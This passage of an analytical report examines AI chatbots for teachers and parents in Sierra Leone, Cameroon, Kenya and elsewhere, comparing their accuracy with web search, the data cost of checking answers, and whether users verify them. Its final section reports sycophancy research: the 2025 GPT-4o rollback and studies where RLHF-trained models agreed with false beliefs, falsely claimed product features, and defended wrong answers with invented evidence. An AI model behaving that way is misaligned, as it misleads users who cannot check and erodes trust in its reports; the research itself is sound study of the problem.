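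Only 2.2 per cent of the results had a Sierra Leonean web address. The paper classes 86 per cent as American, but it counts every .com or .org address as American, and people in many countries use those. The education ministry's site supplied 1.6 per cent of results, including syllabuses and lesson plans that would be the best check on what a class should learn. But 92 per cent of these results were PDF files laid out for printing, some over a hundred pages long, and hard to read on a phone.

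### How teachers elsewhere rated the answers

To compare quality, the researchers recruited 25 teachers from around the world as raters through Prolific, an online survey platform. They drew 100 of the Sierra Leonean questions at random and showed each rater ten. Each question came with one response, either the chatbot's answer or the main text of one of Google's top five results. The raters didn't know where the responses came from. They could look things up in books or on the web but were told not to ask an AI chatbot. According to Björkegren's slides for *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, they also had to cite sources when they judged correctness.

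The raters marked 10 per cent of the AI answers as containing inaccurate information, against 31 per cent of the search results. On a five-point scale they scored the AI answers 1.23 points higher for relevance, 1.12 higher for helpfulness and 0.6 higher for being knowledgeable and correct. The sample was small, with 25 people rating ten responses each. About two-thirds of the 250 ratings were of AI answers, so the percentages correspond to roughly 17 AI answers and 26 search results. The difference in inaccuracy is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023), but its size is uncertain.

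The 31 per cent also includes faults other than false statements. When the raters explained their marks, some said that a page made unfounded claims, but others complained that it was off the subject or answered only part of the question. One question about "effect" brought up a page about "affect". A person using Google would see that mistake and go on to the next result, but each rater had only one page, chosen at random from the top five, and had to judge it as if it were a reply.

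Blinding also hid who had published each web page, since the raters saw only the extracted text. A teacher who opens a page can see whether it belongs to the education ministry or to somebody selling homework answers, and can give it more or less weight. The design was right for comparing the text alone, but it undervalues the page as a second source for checking an answer.

Teachers from other countries also find it hard to notice an answer that is wrong for Sierra Leone, such as one that follows a foreign syllabus. The researchers replaced three questions that named people, places or organisations in the country, for confidentiality, so the sample had fewer of the local questions on which the model and the raters were both likely to be weakest. Most of the other questions asked for basic, widely known facts, on which language models make fewer mistakes. A low error rate on school science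 is weak evidence of how well the same model would answer questions about a child's medicine.

The researchers themselves confirmed at least three false claims among the 100 AI answers. These were that English has no two-letter words (the same answer then listed some), that a correct Excel formula was wrong, and that the Dead Sea is the saltiest body of water on Earth. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared, and its replacement, GPT-4o mini, got all three right. Current models would very likely do better still, so 10 per cent is a poor estimate of how often an assistant is wrong on such questions in late 2026. The remaining errors may be harder for a teacher to notice than an obvious contradiction like the one about two-letter words.

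Other comparisons, on different questions, also favour AI over search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure only if the relevant links on the first page contained only false information, which is fairer to search than judging one page at a time. The computer scientist Fernández-Pichel told Vaccines Today (*Vaccine information*) that language models gave more focused answers on health than search engines did. But about 10 to 15 per cent of the models' answers were inaccurate, an error rate Fernández-Pichel considered too high for medical decisions.

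### Cheap answers and heavy checks

For a teacher with a weak signal and little money for data, these results make a good case for the chatbot. She can afford its answers, and on basic questions they are more likely to be right than a page picked from Google's top results. Few of these teachers used search much before, so for many the realistic alternative was a book, a colleague or nothing. Björkegren and colleagues also cite web traffic research that found low- and lower-middle-income countries account for about 15 per cent of the world's search traffic but about 25 per cent of visits to chatbots.

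By the same measurements, checking an answer on one web page takes thousands of times as much data as asking the question. A teacher who asks about the Dead Sea gets an answer in a moment, but she has to load a 2.5-megabyte page to learn that several lakes are saltier. If she asks more questions because asking is cheap, she can check a smaller share of the answers with the same data.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how many errors it would catch. Suppose, using the raters' figures, that 10 of every 100 answers and 31 of every 100 pages contain an error, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. If the teacher opens one page for each of 100 answers, she uses about 250 megabytes of data, costing about 24 cents. She would be able to correct about 7 of the 10 wrong answers, at 3.5 cents each, but would also get bad information on about 28 of the 90 right ones. The true number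 would be lower than 28, since raters marked down many pages only for being off the subject. For a teacher about to explain something to a class of 42, the average in Sierra Leonean primary schools, 3.5 cents per corrected error seems a reasonable price. The time on a slow network and the work of deciding which source to believe may well put her off more than the money.

A teacher can also check an answer in a textbook, which uses no data. In the survey, 68.5 per cent of teachers said they consulted books for information about teaching. A trained teacher can also recognise some errors from her own knowledge. Teachers with a bachelor's degree used the chatbot more than twice as much as the others, although there were few of them and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If that pattern is real, the heaviest users were the people best able to catch the chatbot's mistakes. A parent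 with a sick child has no such training or textbook. Björkegren and colleagues warn against relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without the kind of review that teachers can give.

Most of the difference in data comes from the format of web pages. The average page in the study had 3,311 words of main text. As plain text, with the same number of bytes per word as the chatbot's answers, that would take up about 17 kilobytes, less than 1 per cent of the data the page used. If an assistant or a publisher sent only the text, reading a whole page would take about 21 times as much data as reading an answer, instead of 3,107 times. A single relevant paragraph would take no more data than the answer. The teacher would still have to trust whoever extracted the text, but she could check the answer against a named source at almost no cost.

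### When the chatbot doesn't load

A pilot in Cameroon found that bad connections can affect a chatbot even though text messages use very little data. Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs*, tested a training chatbot with primary school teachers at a one-week workshop in the eastern town of Bertoua in September 2025. The teachers had about 30 minutes of guided use each day, and 47 completed the final survey.

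With this chatbot, unlike theTeacher.AI, teachers moved through short lessons by choosing from menus and couldn't ask open questions. A charity's trainer prepared the lessons with help from a language model and reviewed them. The lessons included some pictures and video, which use far more data than text.

Weak coverage and a lack of data often interrupted the sessions. Teachers described slow loading and activities they couldn't finish, and one said that "the only difficulty is the network". This happened in a workshop with staff on hand, so it would probably happen more often to a teacher alone in a village. The 0.80 kilobytes in Sierra Leone is the size of an answer that arrives, and someone whose data has run out and whose operator doesn't offer free WhatsApp can't receive one.

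The teachers still slightly preferred the chatbot to an online form, rating its usability at 7.82 and the form's at 7.33. They found the two about equally easy to learn. The comparison is weak because everyone filled in the form first, as a test before the training, so they had more practice by the time they used the chatbot, which also had more interesting content.

In the pilot, 30 of 48 teachers named Meta AI as the main AI tool they already used, and eight named ChatGPT. Meta AI led in this small group even though WhatsApp was still open to rival assistants, which Meta shut out four months later. One teacher explained that Meta AI was "already there". Some teachers worried that newcomers would accept answers that looked correct but didn't fit their situation, and one said AI could make people think less because the answers come so quickly.

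In Sierra Leone, the mobile operator Africell has a chatbot, AfriGPT, that works by SMS, so people can use it without a smartphone or mobile data. Chats are unlimited. The Oxford Internet Institute, where researchers are studying AfriGPT, reports more than 6,000 interactions a day, which means it handles about as many in a week as theTeacher.AI did in the whole study. But someone with a basic phone and no data cannot open a web page to check an answer, and has to find a book, another person or another phone.

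## Whether users question and check answers: a WhatsApp trial, a survey and an experiment

A person who gets an answer from an assistant can act on it straight away or check it first. Suppose the answer is right with probability *p*, acting on a wrong answer costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and always reveals an error. Acting unchecked then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while checking costs *c* every time. Checking is the better choice when

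(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

If an assistant is right nine times in ten and a mistake would cost its user $4, acting on its answers without checking costs an average of 40 cents per question. A user should therefore check if doing so takes 20 cents' worth of data and time, but not if it takes 70 cents' worth. Over 100 questions, the first user spends $20 on checks and acts on no errors. The second acts on ten errors and loses $40, which is less than the $70 that checking would have cost.

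At the same accuracy, the mother in Colombia should buy the COP 6,000 package if a wrong dose would cost her more than COP 60,000, which is a little over a day's pay at the minimum wage. A wrong dose could easily cost her more than that.

But she doesn't know how often the assistant is right, so her decision depends on how often she thinks it is. In the table, a mistake still costs $4 and only that belief changes.

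| How often the user thinks the assistant is right | Expected loss if unchecked | Check costs 20 cents | Check costs 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 cents | Check | Check |
| 90% | 40 cents | Check | Don't check |
| 99% | 4 cents | Don't check | Don't check |

When a check costs 70 cents, people check only if they think the assistant is right less than 82.5 per cent of the time. Cutting the price to 20 cents raises that threshold to 95 per cent, so cheaper data would do little to get users who already trust the assistant almost completely to check its answers.

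### Mazes with a price on the right answer

The idea that people weigh mental effort against its reward comes from behavioural economics. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) applied it to overreliance on AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had found that people kept accepting wrong AI suggestions even when the AI gave explanations, and some researchers blamed biases in human thinking. In those experiments, checking an explanation had often taken about as much effort as doing the task alone, and Vasconcelos and colleagues thought people were choosing to skip it.

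Five studies involved 731 crowdworkers in the United States, most of whom had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time in most of the studies. In some versions it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the error.

In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the path. In small mazes, which they could easily solve on their own, seeing the path made no difference. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the path was written out in words, which they had to trace step by step, than when it was highlighted. When the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

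In another study, 114 participants earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. This is good support for the rule, because the same people changed their behaviour when *L* changed.

In these studies, though, checking took time and effort but no money. A maze also contains all the evidence needed to check an answer about it. The mother can't spot a wrong dose by rereading the message unless it includes something to compare the dose with, such as a passage from the hospital's page. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people judged AI answers faster, and no less accurately, when they could see the passages the system had retrieved. With longer answers, such as lists and summaries, they did slightly worse than people who had the whole document.

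### WaLLM, an assistant on WhatsApp

In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) studied people who asked their own questions, whereas the maze studies assigned people a task. The team, at Tufts University in the United States, built a general-purpose assistant called WaLLM and ran it on WhatsApp for 15 months, before Meta closed the app to such services. WaLLM answered in text, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study covers the launch cohort of 96 users over the first 11 months.

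The researchers analysed 360 questions, a random 10 per cent of those typed in the first three months. Health and well-being was the largest subject, at 28 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent in a global study of ChatGPT that the paper cites. People asked WaLLM for meal plans, and asked about aching gums and how soon they could travel after gallstone surgery.

Forty-three of the 360 were requests to verify something, such as whether "they" can put mRNA vaccine in vegetables. These users were using the assistant to check what they had heard elsewhere. If it gets such a question wrong, a person who was trying to be careful ends up with a false belief.

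The researchers rated about 9 per cent of the 360 answers (about 32) unacceptable, either because they were inaccurate or because they presented old information too vaguely for a user to notice its age. Users left nearly two-thirds of these, roughly 20, unchallenged. With so few unacceptable answers, that share could easily have been half or four-fifths.

A challenge meant any visible sign of dissatisfaction in the chat, such as correcting WaLLM, rephrasing the question or asking for another answer. This definition misses users who checked the answer on Google, asked a brother or ignored the advice without saying so. It also counts some users who had no doubts, since a person may rephrase a question because the reply was dull.

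The paper also doesn't report how often users challenged good answers, so it is hard to know whether they noticed the bad ones at all. A button under each reply, "Get Better Answer", fetched a second reply from a more powerful model. The eight heaviest users took about 40 actions involving this button for every 100 questions they typed, though some of those actions were only reading the second reply. Still, users seem to have asked for another answer often enough that a challenge rate of one in three may be close to their ordinary habit.

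The low rate of challenges can't reflect the price of general data, because every challenge the researchers counted happened inside WhatsApp, where asking for a better answer took one tap. Under the rule, when *c* is close to zero, a user should check unless they are nearly certain of the answer or hardly care about it. Both conditions were probably common. Many questions were like naming the seven wonders of the world, where a mistake does no harm. The bad answers mostly concerned news, product details, online content, local matters and WaLLM itself, and few users would lose much by believing them.

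Health is missing from that list, which is somewhat reassuring. But a member of the research team rated the answers and a second person validated the ratings, a method that works better for product details than for advice on multivitamins. The researchers also considered whether users had let errors pass because they were only trying out the service. Most of the unchallenged errors came after the user had been using the service for a while, so this explains few of them.

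These findings can't be generalized to Pakistan or Sudan. The researchers recruited people in both countries and in African communities in the United States by asking participants to bring in others, and they write that they "make no regional claims". The service was for English speakers. Roughly six people, about 6 per cent of users, sent 80 per cent of the questions, so one person with a chronic illness could have moved the health figure by several points. Users in the United States may also have had plenty of general data, and the paper doesn't separate them from users elsewhere.

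A much larger collection of conversations has some of the same limits. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to export their ChatGPT histories. Health was also a distinct use in India and Brazil. But the participants were online gig workers, and the researchers note that the dataset doesn't include people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp. These people are the most likely to have an assistant but no general mobile data.

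### Checking in Kenya and Nigeria, as users describe it

Results from a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria are far more reassuring, with 84.6 per cent saying they cross-check AI answers against an outside source. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) used the survey to measure the extra work users must do when an AI system doesn't suit their circumstances, which they call "alignment debt". Google was the most common place to check, named by 64.5 per cent, followed by academic or official databases and Wikipedia. Most people who checked used a single source.

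The researchers asked what difficulties people had with AI tools and sorted the replies into four kinds. They compared how many people with and without each difficulty said they checked answers. The comparison covers 385 people, and the *p*-values are adjusted for the four tests.

| Difficulty reported | Check, among those with it | Check, among those without it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers or missing sources | 91.5% | 80.8% | 0.037 |
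| Weak signal or slow loading | 80.7% | 87.2% | 0.331 |
| Misunderstood language or culture | 86.0% | 82.7% | 0.906 |
| Trouble writing prompts | 83.3% | 84.6% | 0.973 |

People who had found the answers unreliable were more likely to say they checked them, and this is the only difference that chance doesn't easily explain. It fits the rule, because someone who has seen errors should have a lower estimate of *p*. But checking could also lead people to find the answers unreliable, since those who check more will find more errors.

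The figures for weak signal or slow loading are more directly relevant to cost. People with these problems were 6.5 percentage points less likely to say they checked. Oyemike and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because checking uses the same poor connection. They treat the gap as established in their discussion, but their own test doesn't support that. With samples of this size, the true gap could be anything from about 14 points less checking to 1 point more.

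Even the 6.5-point gap is doubtful because of who is in the comparison group. All 385 people reported at least one of the four difficulties, so those without connection problems must have had a different one. Many of them will have complained of unreliable answers, and people with that complaint check more, which may explain some of the gap.

The survey also barely covered the price of data. It put signal strength and loading time under infrastructure and had no item for people who couldn't afford to open a page. Such people would rarely have seen the 42-item questionnaire, which the researchers advertised on Facebook and X. Of the respondents, 95 per cent were under 35, 85 per cent had been to college or university, and 27 per cent used a paid version of an AI tool. This sample was poorly suited to detecting any gap between people with and without general data in Nairobi or Lagos.

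### "Sometimes" and one answer in eight

People surveyed elsewhere report checking answers at similarly high rates. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they checked at least some of the time. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7 per cent of respondents said they checked some answers but not all, while only 14 people said they always checked and 39 said they never did.

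Records of what people do look very different. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) tracked how often users of several chatbots looked at the references in an answer. ChatGPT's users did so most, but even they hovered over references only about 22 per cent of the time and clicked on them about 12 per cent. Satisfaction scores were still high, mostly above 4, including for a system whose references were less accurate.

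Both sets of figures can be right. The survey in Kenya and Nigeria counted people as checkers if they named any outside source that they used, so 84.6 per cent is the share of people who ever check, not the share of answers they check. Someone who asks eight questions a day and opens a source for one of them can truthfully say they sometimes check, yet they act on the other seven answers without checking them.

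People may also overstate a habit that sounds responsible, as Oyemike and colleagues acknowledge. In a review of the research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies often conflate. A person can doubt an answer and never check it, or check it and miss the error. They warn that studies often use self-reports instead of observing behaviour, and suggest recording which sources people open as a more direct measure.

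Self-reports are better at showing why people check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said that whether they checked depended on the likely consequences of an error. One was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more damage, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed illogical. The first of these reasons is *L* and the last is a judgement about *p*. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9 per cent said that high stakes prompted them to double-check. Self-reports can also change along with behaviour. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), the click logs and participants' own accounts of checking both changed when the chatbot displayed its uncertainty differently.

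### Six questions and a search button

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to log the addresses of the pages people opened while deciding whether to believe a chatbot. The 199 participants, recruited online, each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave an answer to each question, three of them right and three wrong. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other site or chatbot.

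Half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The other half used a warm one, which gave the same answers in an enthusiastic tone, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Unlike a sycophantic assistant, the warm chatbot didn't change its first answer to suit the user.

Yazan and colleagues report that 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but that overreliance persisted. That figure includes people who only sent another message to the chatbot that had given the answer, which is a poor check. About 72 per cent opened at least one outside page, including other AI tools, and 68 per cent opened an ordinary web page.

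Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 checked some answers and not others. They were no more likely to open such a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that judgement often misled them and made them reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

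The same participants also described how they had decided what to trust, and their answers can be compared with records of the web pages they opened. Of the 199, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, but the use of web pages varied for just 54. Only 33 said they always checked, although 82 had opened pages every time. Some of the 115 may have found that all six questions met their conditions. Still, people seem to describe their checking as more selective than it is, and not all of them exaggerate how much they check.

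Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of who checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The paper treats this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but participants answered the trust questions afterwards. Someone who had checked all six answers and found three wrong would have good reason to report low trust. This weakens the evidence that trust prevents checking.

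Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, but the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to nearly fourfold. Warmth also had no clear effect on overall agreement or on how many questions people got right. These results give a tentative reason for concern about friendly assistants.

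Opening more web pages didn't make people more accurate either. The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict and taken the wrong options from misleading search results, so a quick Google search could easily confirm the chatbot's mistake. Searching should help more with ordinary questions. People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, and the paper recommends this as a way to check. But each person was no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more, so people who use several tools may be more accurate anyway.

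If a check catches only a share *d* of errors, it is worth making when *d*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. In the $4 example, a check that catches half of the errors saves 20 cents on average, so even the user who pays 20 cents to check gains nothing. A check is worth even less if it sometimes leads people to reject a right answer.

### How far cost explains unchecked answers

The price of data probably doesn't explain why 28 per cent of the people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment opened no outside page. They were using a desktop browser with a search button on the screen, most likely on connections where another page was free. Their pay may explain some of it. The study paid £12.50 an hour, plus a bonus of 10 pence for a correct answer. Even if participants had known that the chatbot was wrong half the time, a check that always found the right answer would have earned them an extra 5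 pence on average, or about 15 seconds' pay. The 63 who never opened a web page may therefore have been sensible, and the 82 who always did put in more effort than the bonus justified, perhaps out of curiosity or because they dislike being wrong.

The experiment shows that people accepted wrong answers, which is how the paper defines overreliance, but not that they would have been better off checking. The maze studies have the same limitation because they also counted every accepted error as overreliance.

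WaLLM and the experiment both suggest that users would still often accept answers without question if all data were free. WaLLM's users could challenge an answer at no extra data cost but mostly didn't, and over a quarter of the experiment's participants looked at nothing beyond the assistant's answer. People who think the assistant is nearly always right have little reason to check, even when checking is free. Telling them that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to change that. In the American survey, 70 per cent of respondents already said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

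However, these samples include few of the people for whom checking costs the most. The experiment's 82 constant checkers would behave differently if the first page cost them an eighth of a day's pay. Scepticism is of limited use to someone who can't afford to check. The maze studies give good reason to expect that cheaper checks would help people who already have doubts, and that could be a large group because general data is so expensive for people on messaging bundles.

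How much the cost of data affects checking is unknown, because none of these studies varied the price of data or recorded who had any. A randomised trial could do both fairly cheaply. Researchers could give general data to half of a group with WhatsApp-only bundles, give everyone the same assistant, and count how often each half opened the links in its answers. At Colombian prices, a week of data for 500 people would cost COP 3 million to 4 million, or about US$750 to US$1,000.

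## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o update of 2025 and experiments on agreeable assistants

For someone with only WhatsApp data, the cheapest way to check an answer is to question the assistant further. The usefulness of this check depends on how readily the assistant agrees with people. In April 2025, a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT so agreeable that OpenAI rolled the update back within days and then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

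### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

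ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, published on 29 April. Neither account mentions WhatsApp, and it is unconfirmed whether the update reached people using ChatGPT there.

At this stage of training, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that the new signal and these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no figures for how much each one contributed, so the thumbs data may be only part of the cause.

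OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The automated results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. User approval, which had helped train the model, also helped clear it for release. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

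OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with mistakes that users discover later. But if the mother in Colombia gives her child too little paracetamol and the fever passes anyway, she will be as satisfied with the answer a month later as she was that night.

### From approval to agreement

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human approval before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

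In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how a preference for agreeable answers gets into a model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers. The developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers. In the standard version, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

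Suppose a user states a false belief, every answer that agrees with it gets one score, and every answer that corrects it gets another. If a share *q* of raters prefer the agreeing answer, training multiplies the odds that the assistant agrees by

(*q* / (1 − *q*))^β

Training on raters' preferences makes the assistant less sycophantic when most raters prefer the correction, but more sycophantic when a small majority prefer agreement. Harder training makes this increase larger.

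Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake than to ones that correct it. They took quiz questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or an unjustified objection, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the best-scoring response from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

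These reward models therefore favoured the correction more often than not. They favoured agreement slightly more when the user objected to the first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The mother can make a similar check for free, but if she objects to a correct dose, she may talk the assistant out of it.

### When raters cannot tell what is true

Approval is a worse training signal when the people giving it can't judge the answers. Suppose that raters who can tell which answer is true always prefer it, that 70 per cent of the others prefer the one that agrees with the user, and that the assistant starts out agreeing with 30 per cent of false beliefs. The table illustrates this case, with β set to 1 for light training and 3 for heavy training.

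| Raters who can tell | Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Agreement after light training | Agreement after heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 14% | 2% |
| 20% | 56% | 35% | 47% |
| None | 70% | 50% | 84% |

Under these assumptions, training rewards agreeing with false beliefs when fewer than about 29 per cent of raters can tell what is true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, simulated a shop where an assistant had information about the products but customers could see only the prices, so they could check almost nothing it said. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9 per cent of cases before training and 84.5 per cent after training for immediate user satisfaction. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from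 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. A separate test suggested that the model's own estimates still distinguished products with the feature from those without it, but that its claims no longer followed those estimates.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 35 people were given a long passage and only three minutes to judge an AI's answer about it. After the AI was trained on human approval, they accepted 6 to 9 percentage points more of its answers, although the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the experiment and from 47 to 70 per cent in another. The trained model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

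Both experiments used small models that are now old, and companies combine user satisfaction with other signals, as OpenAI does. The results are therefore weak evidence of the size of the problem in ChatGPT or Meta AI, but better evidence of the direction in which training for approval shifts answers when checking is hard.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. Someone who is wrong about a medicine has no reason to mark down an answer that repeats the mistake. If the researchers are right, feedback from people who can't afford to check answers would be especially likely to reward agreement. It is unconfirmed whether Meta trains its assistant on feedback from WhatsApp.

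Research at Meta complicates the idea that human feedback simply rewards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human ratings for signs that people prefer agreement. In one set, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. In many of these comparisons the user was right, so raters had good reason to prefer the agreeable answer.

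When the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena result fits the suspicion that people who rate answers to their own questions favour agreement, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it. Even a modest preference can matter, as in the middle row of the table, where the gap is 12 points and heavy training raises agreement from 30 to 47 per cent.

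Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model under the rules for each of 20 values. On average, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent under rules that favoured the opposite values. That three-point difference is modest, given that they had chosen values likely to show an effect.

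A developer could instead correct the scores. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it on a model. The penalty also requires a program that can recognise a false belief when the user only hints at it.

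### How much agreement tells the user

Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that he can take his tablets with milk. He tells an assistant that he can, and it agrees. If the assistant is honest and judges such beliefs correctly 90 per cent of the time, he should be 90 per cent sure. If it agrees automatically half the time and judges honestly the other half, he should be only about 63 per cent sure. But if he doesn't know about the automatic agreement, he will still be 90 per cent sure.

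The table counts what happens to 200 beliefs like his, of which 100 are true and 100 are false.

| How often the assistant agrees automatically | True beliefs it agrees with | False beliefs it agrees with | Chance that a belief is true if it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| One time in five | 92 | 28 | 77% |
| Half the time | 95 | 55 | 63% |
| Always | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If a belief is equally likely to be true or false, and the assistant automatically agrees with a share *s* of beliefs and judges the rest correctly with probability *a*, then a belief it agrees with is true with probability (*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*) / (1 + *s*).

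This can lead someone who weighs costs carefully to skip a worthwhile check, because he is using the wrong probability. Suppose a mistake would cost the man $4 and a check would cost 70 cents. If he is 90 per cent sure of the answer, he expects to lose 40 cents on average by not checking, so he reasonably skips the check. At the true figure of 63 per cent, the average loss would be about $1.48, and the check would be worth paying for.

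The assistant's disagreement is more reliable than its agreement. It never disagrees automatically in this example, so when it tells the user he is wrong, there is still a 90 per cent chance that it is right. But it corrects only 45 of the 100 false beliefs, while the honest assistant corrects 90.

He can also leave out his own opinion when he asks whether the tablets are safe with milk. This costs nothing and gives the assistant no opinion to agree with. But people often ask an assistant about something they have already heard, as some of WaLLM's users did.

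### Training a model to be warm

Training a model to be friendly can also make it agree with users more. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations to make them warmer while keeping the facts. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

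The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 8.6 points on medical exam questions and 4.9 on general trivia. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user's message included a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, but stayed at 7.4 when the message mentioned how much was at stake. The emotions tested were happiness, sadness and anger. A parent with a feverish child is more likely to express fear, so the result for sadness is only a rough guide to how the models would answer her.

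The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so warmth seems to have affected how the models answered more than what they could do. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

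Using standing instructions to ask an existing model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than retraining one. A charity that sets up a WhatsApp chatbot this way therefore probably risks less than a company that retrains a model.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' answers but did not test whether people believed them. The evidence on belief is weaker, though Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its tone was warm.

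### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

The largest of these experiments on people concerned quarrels with friends, relatives and colleagues. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

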